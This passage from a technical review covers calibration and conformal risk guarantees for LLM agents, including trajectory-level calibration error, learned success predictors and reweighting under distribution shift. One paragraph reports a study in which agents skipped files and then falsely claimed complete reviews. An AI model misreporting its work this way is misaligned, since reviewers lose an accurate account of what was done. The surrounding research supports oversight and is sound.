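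The same pattern could explain a trend on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count calibration and discrimination as separate parts of an agent's predictability. *New Paper*, their announcement of the results, describes how they tested agents based on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and TauBench, which simulates customer service. Each agent did every task five times with reworded instructions and stated its confidence at the end.

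The project's *Key Findings*, covering 24 months of model development, report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, while discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. Overall reliability has risen far less than accuracy. On the leaderboard page *Robustness on GAIA*, an agent with 74.7% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.80, and one with 20.0% accuracy has 0.76.

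An agent can become better calibrated by succeeding at more tasks, without learning anything about its own limits. If it always states 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 50 points when it succeeds on 40% of tasks and by 5 points when it succeeds on 85%. Its overconfidence would grow again if the tasks got harder. HAL's results don't show how much of the improvement in calibration comes from higher success rates, but they are a good reason to report calibration and discrimination separately.

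An agent's final report can't replace a tested confidence estimate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 12 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, by asking them to review collections of files small enough for every model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its report that the review was complete or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. A reviewer who estimates the chance of success from the report alone may therefore be relying on a false account of the work.

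### Calibration at every checkpoint

Calibration is harder to measure during a run than at its end, because the agent gives many estimates for a single outcome, and gives more of them in long runs than in short ones. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this setting, Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE), which the developer computes as follows.

1. Choose the checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the confidence, such as every step.
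2. Pair the confidence at each checkpoint with the final outcome of its run, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Sort all the pairs, from all runs, into bins by confidence.
4. Compute

TC-ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |success rate in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of pairs in bin m, n is the total number of pairs, and the sum runs over all bins that contain any.

A run with 50 checkpoints counts ten times as much as a run with five, so Lin and colleagues also report a version that weights all runs equally. They compute error bars by resampling whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run share an outcome and are not independent.

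Opposite errors can cancel in the pooled figure, so Lin and colleagues report the signed gap at each step as well, which is the mean confidence minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step. They also compare the agent's confidence with a baseline that uses past runs to convert the step number and step limit into a probability of success. Since the limit is the same for every run, the baseline's estimate depends only on the step number.

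The baseline must not use the run's final length, because nobody knows it while the agent is still working. In one experiment, runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for runs that reached the six-step limit. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65.

Lin and colleagues tested four models that stated at every step how likely they were to succeed. Two answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by looking up articles, with at most six steps per question. The other two carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with at most 50 steps per task. In the table, a positive gap means overconfidence, and for ALFWorld, "early" means steps 1 to 10 and "late" means steps 41 to 50.

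| Task and model | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were much more overconfident late in a run than early. Successful runs tend to finish sooner, so those that last are mostly failures, but the models did not lower their estimates nearly enough. Llama's late gap of 0.832 means its stated confidence averaged at least 83% when at most 17% of the remaining runs would succeed. Gemini's figure is less certain because only 13 of its checkpoints came late in a run.

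Qwen2.5-32B drifted steadily from underconfidence at the first step to overconfidence at the sixth, which its pooled score of 0.125 did not show. Fitting one correction curve to all the checkpoints improved the pooled score to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, because most checkpoints were early and so determined the curve. A developer who uses confidence to stop runs that are failing needs it to be accurate late in the run, where this correction helped least.

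Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did. In ALFWorld, the step number separated successes from failures far better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where nearly all runs are short, the step number carries little information. Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was more than 0.2 higher. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to tell which was better.

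A calibration score can be misleading on its own, as recalibrating Llama's confidence shows. A non-decreasing correction curve brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, the best result of any method tested on that model. But the curve replaced nearly every estimate with 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. This share is lower than the success rate because failed runs last longer and contribute more checkpoints. The resulting AUROC was 0.50, so the recalibrated estimates were no better than chance at separating successful runs from failed ones.

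ALFWorld includes a planner that computes how far the agent is from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could also locate the first step that set each run back. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models were on average more than 84% confident in their action at that step. The agent later recovered the lost progress in about six runs out of ten, but no more than one in ten of the runs with such a setback succeeded. A warning late in the run would often leave too few steps to act on it.

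How early a useful warning can come probably depends on the task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that, for all three models tested, confidence partway through a run predicted the outcome better in coding than in research, where the agent gathers information to answer a question. This may be because coding agents change files, so an early mistake constrains what follows, whereas a research agent can easily drop a poor line of search.

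### Carrying a learned calibrator to new tasks

If an agent's own estimates are poor, a developer can train a separate model to predict success from the record of a run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to the tokens it generated during the run. It computes 48 features from them, such as how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how many steps it has. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability of success. Because there are few weights to fit, a few hundred labelled runs are enough for training. However, the method needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

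On runs from the same dataset as its training data, HTC was better calibrated than the agent's stated confidence on factual questions (ECE 0.068 against 0.121), hard science questions (0.102 against 0.454) and the broad expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam (0.031 against 0.656). Its gains in discrimination were smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, its AUROC was 0.644, against 0.614 for stated confidence.

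Zhang and colleagues then trained the calibrator on one dataset and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares this transferred calibrator with one trained on the target dataset.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, trained on target | ECE, transferred | AUROC, trained on target | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
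| SimpleQA | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (hard science) | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Transfer worked well between similar tasks and in some less obvious cases, such as from exam questions to yes-or-no questions. In the last row, the transferred calibrator ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained there, but its estimates were off by 50 points on average. The most likely reason is that agents succeed far less often on that test than on MMLU-Pro, and the calibrator's estimates still reflected the higher success rate. If so, a small labelled sample from the new task could correct most of the error. On GPQA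 the AUROC also fell, and adjusting the overall level of the estimates cannot restore it.

Training on a wider mixture helped. A calibrator trained on seven datasets and applied to GAIA had a slightly better ECE than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). An outside test of HTC was less favourable. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026), which is mainly about agents changed by reinforcement learning, also applied HTC across question-answering datasets. The AUROC was 0.67 and 0.65 on two of them but only 0.53 and 0.48 on two others, so even the ranking doesn't always carry over to a new task.

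### Applying an outcome predictor to new agents

Other predictors estimate the outcome of a run while it is still in progress. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses the opening parts of past runs to train one model to predict success and another to predict failure, and ends a run as soon as either model is confident enough. This saves money when a developer is testing many agents, but only if the models' confidence is accurate.

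A confident prediction can be wrong even on a familiar benchmark. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a similar predictor that stops a run once its confidence exceeds 90%. On new tasks from two benchmarks it had trained on, it was right in 84% and 90% of the runs it stopped. On a third benchmark, of simulated medical consultations, its accuracy was near chance at every confidence threshold. It stopped fewer runs there, but at a threshold of 80% it still stopped a quarter of all runs.

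Cao tested predictors on unfamiliar agents, using the *EarlyEval* design and 4,989 runs by ten coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Across the ten held-out agents, the predictor made 2,822 early predictions, wrongly predicting success 132 times and failure 52 times. Its predictions of failure were 11 points too confident overall, mostly because of one agent whose recorded runs had all succeeded, so all 25 failures predicted for it were wrong. Without that agent, predictions of failure were about four points too confident.

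To test whether some agents are harder to predict than others, Cao left out two agents at a time, trained a predictor on the other eight and compared its errors on the two left out. The median difference was 1.8 points for predicted successes, over all 45 pairs, and 3.9 points for predicted failures, over the 35 pairs that had enough of them. This is encouraging for developers who want to reuse a predictor.

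After correction, gpt-5-mini still had a gap of about 14 points in predicted successes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 11 points in predicted failures. Both errors persisted whichever other agents were in the training data. Raising the threshold from 90% to 97.5% widened gpt-5-mini's gap from 11 points to 17. A developer could not have detected either agent's error from the overall average.

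Cao looked for the same errors on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, and could neither confirm nor rule them out. For gpt-5-mini, the predictor never reached the confidence it needed to predict a success. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted 45 failures with a gap of six points, which could be due to chance. Before relying on such a predictor for a new agent, a developer should therefore let a sample of that agent's runs finish and compare the early predictions with the results.

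### Training the agent to predict its own outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains the agent itself to give better estimates instead of adding a second model. The agent states its confidence c with every action. At the end of the run, each step earns a calibration reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed. As with the squared penalty for single answers, the expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success. The training method already makes several attempts at each task, so collecting the outcomes requires no extra runs.

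Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld with four variants of this reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

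Training also made confidence better at separating successful runs from failed ones. In the first three steps, when the step number barely predicts the outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, compared with 49% before training.

This gain could mean that the agent had learned which tasks are hard for it or that it could tell when an attempt was going wrong. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes any difference in difficulty. In ALFWorld, training brought no detectable improvement on this comparison. The trained agent recognized hard tasks sooner, from its first step, but was no better at noticing that a particular attempt was failing. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved results on the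 same comparison by 0.07 over the first three steps.

A developer could use such an agent's early confidence to decide which tasks to hand to a person or a stronger model, but has less reason to rely on it to stop an attempt midway. Hathidara also trained a separate agent for each environment and tested it on new tasks from that environment. No one has yet tested whether an agent trained in one setting would give honest estimates in another.

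## Going from single steps to the whole run

Developers can often check a single step more easily than a whole task. They can see whether a tool call was valid, or whether a retrieved document contains the fact the agent needed, long before they know how the run ends. But someone deciding whether to trust the agent needs to know the chance that the whole run succeeds. That chance is hard to calculate from the figures for single steps because small failure rates compound and steps depend on one another.

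### How small failure rates compound

Suppose an agent fails each step with probability λ, independently of earlier steps, and one failed step ruins the task. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability (1 − λ)^T. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the success rate of 50-step runs falls from 60.5% to 36.4%. In a sample of 300 steps, that rise means about six failures instead of three, a difference a developer could easily attribute to chance. Yet a confidence estimate for the whole run based on the old rate would be 24 percentage points too high.

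Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant failure rate also explains how agents perform on longer tasks. He used results from METR, a research organization that measures a task's length by how long a human needs for it. If the failure rate per human minute is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about one quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

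Later analyses found that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than this model predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a failure rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 5%, for an average of 2.6% at the first step. After 50 steps, 90% of the easy runs but only 8% of the hard ones have not failed. The average failure rate among the surviving runs is now 0.6% per step, even though no task's own rate has changed. About 49% of all runs get through the 50 steps, whereas a constant rate of 2.6% would give 27%.

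Repeating each task helps separate the two explanations. If every task has its own constant failure rate, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, then two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found that both runs succeeded more often than this for all five frontier models, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In a later release, the result depended on how the human times were measured. Zhao also notes that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty, and that settling the question would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

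*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides some direct evidence that failure rates rise over a run. In its experiments, models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. A developer therefore can't predict the success rate of a long run by measuring the success rate per step on short runs and raising it to the power of the number of steps.

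### Why calibrated step confidences don't multiply

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying step confidences can give the wrong probability for the whole run, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent's two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each confidence is still 50% and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

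For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both steps succeed 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the run succeeds 83.7% of the time instead of the 81% that multiplication gives. There is also a product that is always exact as long as the run succeeds only if every step does:

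Pr(run succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

where q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the coin example, q₁ is 1/2 and q₂ is either 1 or 0, which gives the right answer in both cases. Ordinary step calibration doesn't provide these conditional probabilities, because it averages over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong.

In ALFWorld's household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that steps were more likely to succeed when all earlier ones had. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the success rate of sequences longer than a few steps. If the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too high, this positive dependence between steps can't explain the error, so the developer should look for a fault in the stated confidences.

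With three or more steps, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how often a run contains a failure. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, constructs two three-step systems in which each step fails half the time and any two steps fail together 27% of the time. Yet 73% of runs contain a failure in one system and 96% in the other. Adding up the steps' failure rates and subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower limit on the risk when there are three or more steps, but a developer needs an upper limit.

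All these products also assume that a failed step can't be repaired. Real agents often recover, for example by repeating a failed call or reopening the right file. A developer could instead count a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. The product is then exact by definition, but nobody can observe this kind of success during the run. Estimating it is the same problem as estimating whether the run will succeed.

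Late steps are also the hardest to measure, since few runs get there without a failure. With 1,000 runs and a failure rate of 5% per step, only about 81 runs reach step 50 without a failure. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is then 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 at the first step, so a drift from 5% to 7% would go unnoticed at step 50. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend giving the number of runs behind each figure when reporting calibration at each checkpoint.

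### Dividing an error budget among the steps

A developer can get a guarantee for the whole run without estimating how errors at different steps are related. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is never more than the sum of the chances for the individual steps. To keep the chance of missing the right action at any point in a 50-step run to at most 10%, the developer can limit each step's prediction set to a 0.2% chance of missing it. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction.

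This approach requires a very low miss rate at every step. With a miss rate of 0.2% and n calibration cases, split conformal prediction uses the score at position 0.998 × (n + 1), in ascending order, as its threshold, so it needs at least 499 cases. With exactly 499, the threshold is the largest score, so one odd case can determine it. With fewer, the only valid set is the one that contains every option. Each of the 50 steps needs its own 499 cases, including the late steps that few runs reach.

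Multiplying the steps' coverage instead of adding their miss rates would raise the miss rate allowed per step only from 0.200% to 0.211%. Li proves that multiplying is valid if each step's miss rate also holds among runs with no earlier miss, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't ensure.

Dividing the budget is more practical for short pipelines. Li tested it on a two-stage system in which a language model classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. With a total budget of 10%, both sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of cases on average, over six models and two datasets. Part of the budget went unused because some cases were hard at both stages, and two misses in the same case spoil only one run. Given enough cases with results recorded for both stages, Li could count spoiled runs directly and prove a bound 13.7% tighter than the divided budget. Bounding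 each stage and their overlap separately gave an improvement of only 0.6%.

None of this protects against distribution shift. When Li applied classifiers trained and calibrated on one dataset to traffic from another, every prediction set missed the right answer in all 12 tests, even in one where the model's top choice was right 78% of the time. But 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, which software can detect without knowing the right answers.

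### Calibrating on the worst step

If a developer can collect complete runs, each run can serve as one calibration case. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot whose language model chooses from a short list of possible next actions. For each calibration run, its method, KnowNo, records the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. Split conformal prediction turns these lowest probabilities into a single threshold. When the robot is in use, it keeps all actions whose probability reaches the threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

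This works because the correct action is in the set at every step if, and only if, its lowest probability during the run reaches the threshold. The developer doesn't have to divide the allowed error rate among the steps, and a 10% miss rate requires at least nine calibration runs, no matter how many steps each has. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about four hours to label, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the calibration set they had drawn. Longer runs still tend to produce larger sets, because the lowest probability tends to fall as the number of steps grows, which lowers the threshold.

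A robot's actions affect what it sees next, which would normally make old runs a poor guide to new ones. In Ren and colleagues' calibration runs, every earlier action is correct. During use, the person's answers keep the robot on the same path as long as the set of possible actions includes the correct one. The robot can leave that path only after a set omits the correct action, and the method already counts any such run as a failure. The guarantee therefore depends on the person always choosing correctly, the robot being able to carry out the chosen action, and new tasks coming from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

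In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to someone's preferences, which it only partly knew. It completed 38% of the tasks when it never asked for help and 74% when it could ask, just short of the 75% target. It got that close mainly by asking a person for help, which it did in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026), short for pipeline-aware split conformal prediction, applies the same calculation to pipelines of language software. It takes the highest score across all stages, where a high score means low confidence, and calibrates one threshold for that maximum. Ren and colleagues had already done the equivalent with the lowest probability, which is one minus the highest score, though Kotte believes PASC is the first method to reduce the problem to a single maximum score.

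Kotte tested a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and assigns them types. With a 90% target, all three stages stayed within their thresholds in 96.4% of cases under PASC, in 93.4% with a divided budget, and in 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% threshold. In a synthetic extension to six stages with separate thresholds, all six stayed within them in only about 53% of cases, which matches 0.9 to the sixth power.

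With an 80% target, however, PASC reached only 76.6% coverage. Kotte attributes this to the shape of the score distribution, but the theorem holds for any distribution, so a more likely cause is that the test sentences were not exchangeable with the calibration sentences. For the stage that finds names, coverage at a 90% target was 86.0% on the original test set but averaged 90.2% when Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random.

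These percentages have a more basic problem, which is that the scores Kotte describes use the probability of the label the model predicted, not of the correct label. The percentages therefore measure how often all three stages were confident enough, whether or not they were right. So PASC's 100% on Twitter and Wikipedia text isn't evidence that it withstands distribution shift. The theorem is sound if a developer computes the scores from the correct labels and has scores from every stage on the same calibration cases. Li recommends PASC where such shared calibration data exist, and separate audits for pipelines whose stages come from different suppliers and can't be calibrated together.

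### Keeping the sound part of a run

Rejecting a whole run because of one late mistake wastes the work that came before it. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROP, a procedure that certifies only the beginning of a model's written reasoning. A separate scoring method, such as a model trained to check reasoning, gives each step a risk score. CROP keeps all steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold and sends the rest for review or repair.

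To set the threshold, a developer needs past reasoning with every error marked. For each candidate threshold, software counts the examples in which the kept part contains an error. CROP uses the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of such examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of examples and α is the accepted risk. If new examples are exchangeable with old ones, the chance that the kept part contains a marked error is at most α. The steps within an example can depend on one another in any way, and the scores needn't be accurate, although poor scores will leave little to keep.

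In one example, a word problem about trading cards, the model did not subtract eight lost cards from the total. The faulty step scored 0.47, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the steps before it, and a second attempt from that point gave the right answer. The last four steps of the original solution scored below 0.05 even though they carried the error forward, so a rule that selected low-scoring steps wherever they occurred would have kept them.

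With a 5% risk target, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps on an arithmetic dataset, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepts or rejects the whole solution. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, it kept 81.6% compared with 77.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The advantage may be larger for agents, whose runs take longer to repeat. But the agent may already have changed files or sent messages after the certified part, so a developer can restart from there only if those actions can be undone.

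### Calibrating a score for the whole run

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines all the step scores of a run instead of using only the worst. The method determines whether to accept an agent's finished work or intervene, for example by searching again or passing the case to a person. It covers retrieval and tool calls as well as the final answer, because an answer can look fine even when the agent based it on the wrong document.

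1. Give each step j of each past run a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, using information that will also be available in deployment.
2. Combine the scores into a run score, S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).
3. Have a person or a checking program determine whether each run failed.
4. For each candidate threshold, count the past runs that failed even though their score was low enough for the agent's work to be accepted.
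5. Choose the highest threshold for which (1 + that count) / (n + 1) is at most the target α.

With 499 past runs and a target of 0.08, the threshold may let through at most 39 failed runs, since (39 + 1)/(499 + 1) = 0.08. Three steps with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give a run score of 0.16, while 50 steps with a score of 0.02 each give 0.64. The formula for the run score is the naive product from the coin example, but it does no harm here because the score only has to rank runs, and the threshold comes from how the past runs actually ended. A poor ranking makes the method reject more good runs, but the guarantee still holds.

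If a new run is exchangeable with the past ones, the theorem bounds the chance that it is both accepted and a failure by α. Steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the calculation treats the run as a single case. Opoku and Banahene count a run as failed if any step failed, which penalizes agents that recover from their mistakes. A developer could judge failure by the outcome of the task instead, and the same proof would apply.

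To deal with drift, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one. The weight of past run i is proportional to exp(−d_i/h), where d_i is its distance from the current run in a set of measured features, and h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. These weights express similarity, and unlike likelihood-ratio weights they don't correct exactly for a known change in the inputs. Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. The effective sample size,

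n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

is the number of equally weighted runs that would carry as much information. If 100 of 1,000 runs share all the weight equally, it is 100.

A second theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk under drift is at most

α + L × W.

Here W is the distance between the distributions of new runs and weighted past runs, and L is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. The theorem applies only to a threshold whose weighted risk on past runs is at most α − ε, where ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2 n_eff)) and m is the number of candidate thresholds. In the most realistic of Opoku and Banahene's tests, the effective sample size n_eff averaged 321. With ten candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, ε would be 0.091, more than the target α of 0.08. Even a threshold that rejected every run could not then meet the condition.

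L and W are also unknown in practice. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from how much failure rates differed between groups of past runs, using the 90th percentile of the measured slopes. For W, they use the distance between the average new run and the weighted average of past runs. Either estimate can be too low, since a tenth of the measured slopes are steeper and two groups of runs can have the same average but differ in other ways. They add ε to the product of the two estimates and call the result a drift margin.

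In a simulated test with drift, the median margin was 0.675, while the measured risk was 0.003. Adding the margin to the target gives a risk limit of about 0.76, which is too loose to help anyone decide whether to deploy an agent. Simple counting gives a much tighter limit, because the system intervened in 97.7% of these runs, so at most 2.3% could have been both accepted and wrong. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning signal, not an exact guarantee.

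### How the method performed

The table shows the risk after drift began in five tests, each with a target risk of 0.08. The "whole run, fixed" column shows results for the same run-level approach without weights or other adjustments for drift. The intervention rate is the share of runs that ToolChain-CRC did not accept.

| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed | ToolChain-CRC | Intervention rate |
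|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 0.104 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 67.7% (whole test) |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 0.104 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 85.2% (whole test) |
| Retrieval of public text passages | 0.317 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 68.6% |
| Scripted question answering | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 58.1% |
| Running agent loop | 0.355 | 0.229 | 0.055 | 86.4% (after drift) |

Calibrating only on the final answer missed the target every time. In the first four tests, most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run, and adjusting for drift added little. The same was true in a separate comparison on simulated data. The adjustments lowered the risk from 0.004 to 0.002, but interventions rose from 87.0% to 90.4%.

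The adjustments made a clear difference only in the running agent loop. The fixed rule's risk there was almost three times the target, which is possible because its guarantee doesn't apply once new runs differ from old ones. ToolChain-CRC brought the risk below the target, but the conditions were extreme. After the drift, retrieval failed in 91.4% of tasks, so any safe rule had to reject most of the agent's work.

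The test conditions were far from those of a deployed agent. Two of the five tests were pure simulations. The others used SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and Opoku and Banahene created the drift themselves by adding irrelevant passages and making retrieval less accurate. Even the running loop used tools that always return the same result for the same input, and no test called a commercial language model. The tests show that a score based on the final answer can miss earlier failures, but they can't show how well the similarity weights would work after a real change in an agent's model or tools.

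### When few runs are accepted

A risk of 0.055 in the table means that 5.5% of all runs were both accepted and wrong. The error rate among accepted runs can be higher. Someone who relies on the accepted work needs this second rate, called the selective risk, which is the risk in the table divided by the acceptance rate.

In the running agent loop, ToolChain-CRC accepted 13.6% of runs after the drift. Runs that were both accepted and wrong made up 5.5% of the total, so about 40% of accepted runs were wrong. Calibrating on the final answer alone was worse, at about 81%. But a user who read the target of 0.08 as a promise that at most 8% of accepted runs would fail would be badly misled.

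The guarantee allows even worse results. With a target of 0.08, the selective risk can be 8% if the agent's work is always accepted, 16% if half is accepted, and 53% if only 15% is. If the acceptance rate is 8% or lower, the guarantee holds even if every accepted run is wrong.

A system can even meet the target without being able to recognize failures. If an agent fails in 40% of its runs and software rejects 80% of all runs at random, only 8% of all runs are both accepted and wrong, yet 40% of the accepted runs are still failures. To limit errors to 10% of accepted runs at an acceptance rate of 15%, a developer would need a target of 0.015 instead of 0.08. The stricter target would lower the acceptance rate, so the developer would have to measure the rate again and adjust the target until it equaled 10% of the acceptance rate.

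## Reweighting old calibration data to match new inputs

An old calibration set can still be useful after an agent's tasks change. If hard tasks have become more common, the set probably still contains some, but too few, so the developer can give each of them more weight when computing the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) worked out the correct weights in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Their method needs no outcomes for the new tasks. It keeps the conformal guarantee as long as the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, the old data include every kind of input that now occurs, and the developer knows how much more or less common each kind has become.

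### Computing the weighted threshold

Suppose an agent picks a tool for each request, and a developer has calibrated its prediction sets on 1,000 past requests, 800 easy and 200 hard. The sets contain the right tool for 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones, so coverage is the intended 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the mix then shifts to 40% easy and 60% hard, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before.

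To correct this, the developer weights each case by the likelihood ratio of its input:

w(x) = (probability of x under new conditions) / (probability of x under old conditions).

An easy request gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and a hard one 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The developer then computes the threshold for a new request as follows.

1. Score the calibration cases as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
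2. Add up the weights of all calibration cases and the weight of the new request.
3. Go through the calibration scores from lowest to highest, adding up the weights, until they reach 90% of that total. The score at that point is the threshold.
4. If the calibration weights never reach 90% of the total, keep every option.

The new request's weight counts toward the total but not toward the 90% that must fall at or below the threshold, because its score is unknown and the method cautiously treats it as infinite. In the example, the calibration weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000. A new hard request brings the total to 1,003, so the calibration examples that score at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 902.7. At the old threshold, their combined weight is only 0.95 × 400 + 0.70 × 600 = 800, so the threshold must rise. At the new threshold, the sets might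 contain the right tool for about 98% of easy requests and 85% of hard ones, which gives about 90% in the new mix.

The proof pools all the cases, old and new, without marking which one is new. Each case would be equally likely to be the new one if there were no shift, but under a shift the chance is proportional to the case's weight. A given hard request is therefore six times as likely to be the new one as a given easy request. The chance of each outcome given its input is the same under old and new conditions, so it cancels out of the comparison. The new score therefore lands above the weighted threshold at most 10% of the time. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change this result, because only their ratios matter.

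Weighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², from 1,000 to 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500. Coverage therefore varies between calibration sets as it would with 500 equally weighted cases, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. Tibshirani and colleagues also note that coverage has no useful upper limit in general, because a single heavy case can raise the threshold enough to put coverage far above the target.

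If a developer can tell easy requests from hard ones, a separate threshold for each works better here. With enough calibration cases of both kinds, separate thresholds give 90% coverage for each kind whatever the mix, while the weighted threshold covers only 85% of hard requests. Weights are more useful when inputs differ in many ways at once and don't fall into a few clear groups.

### Estimating the ratios

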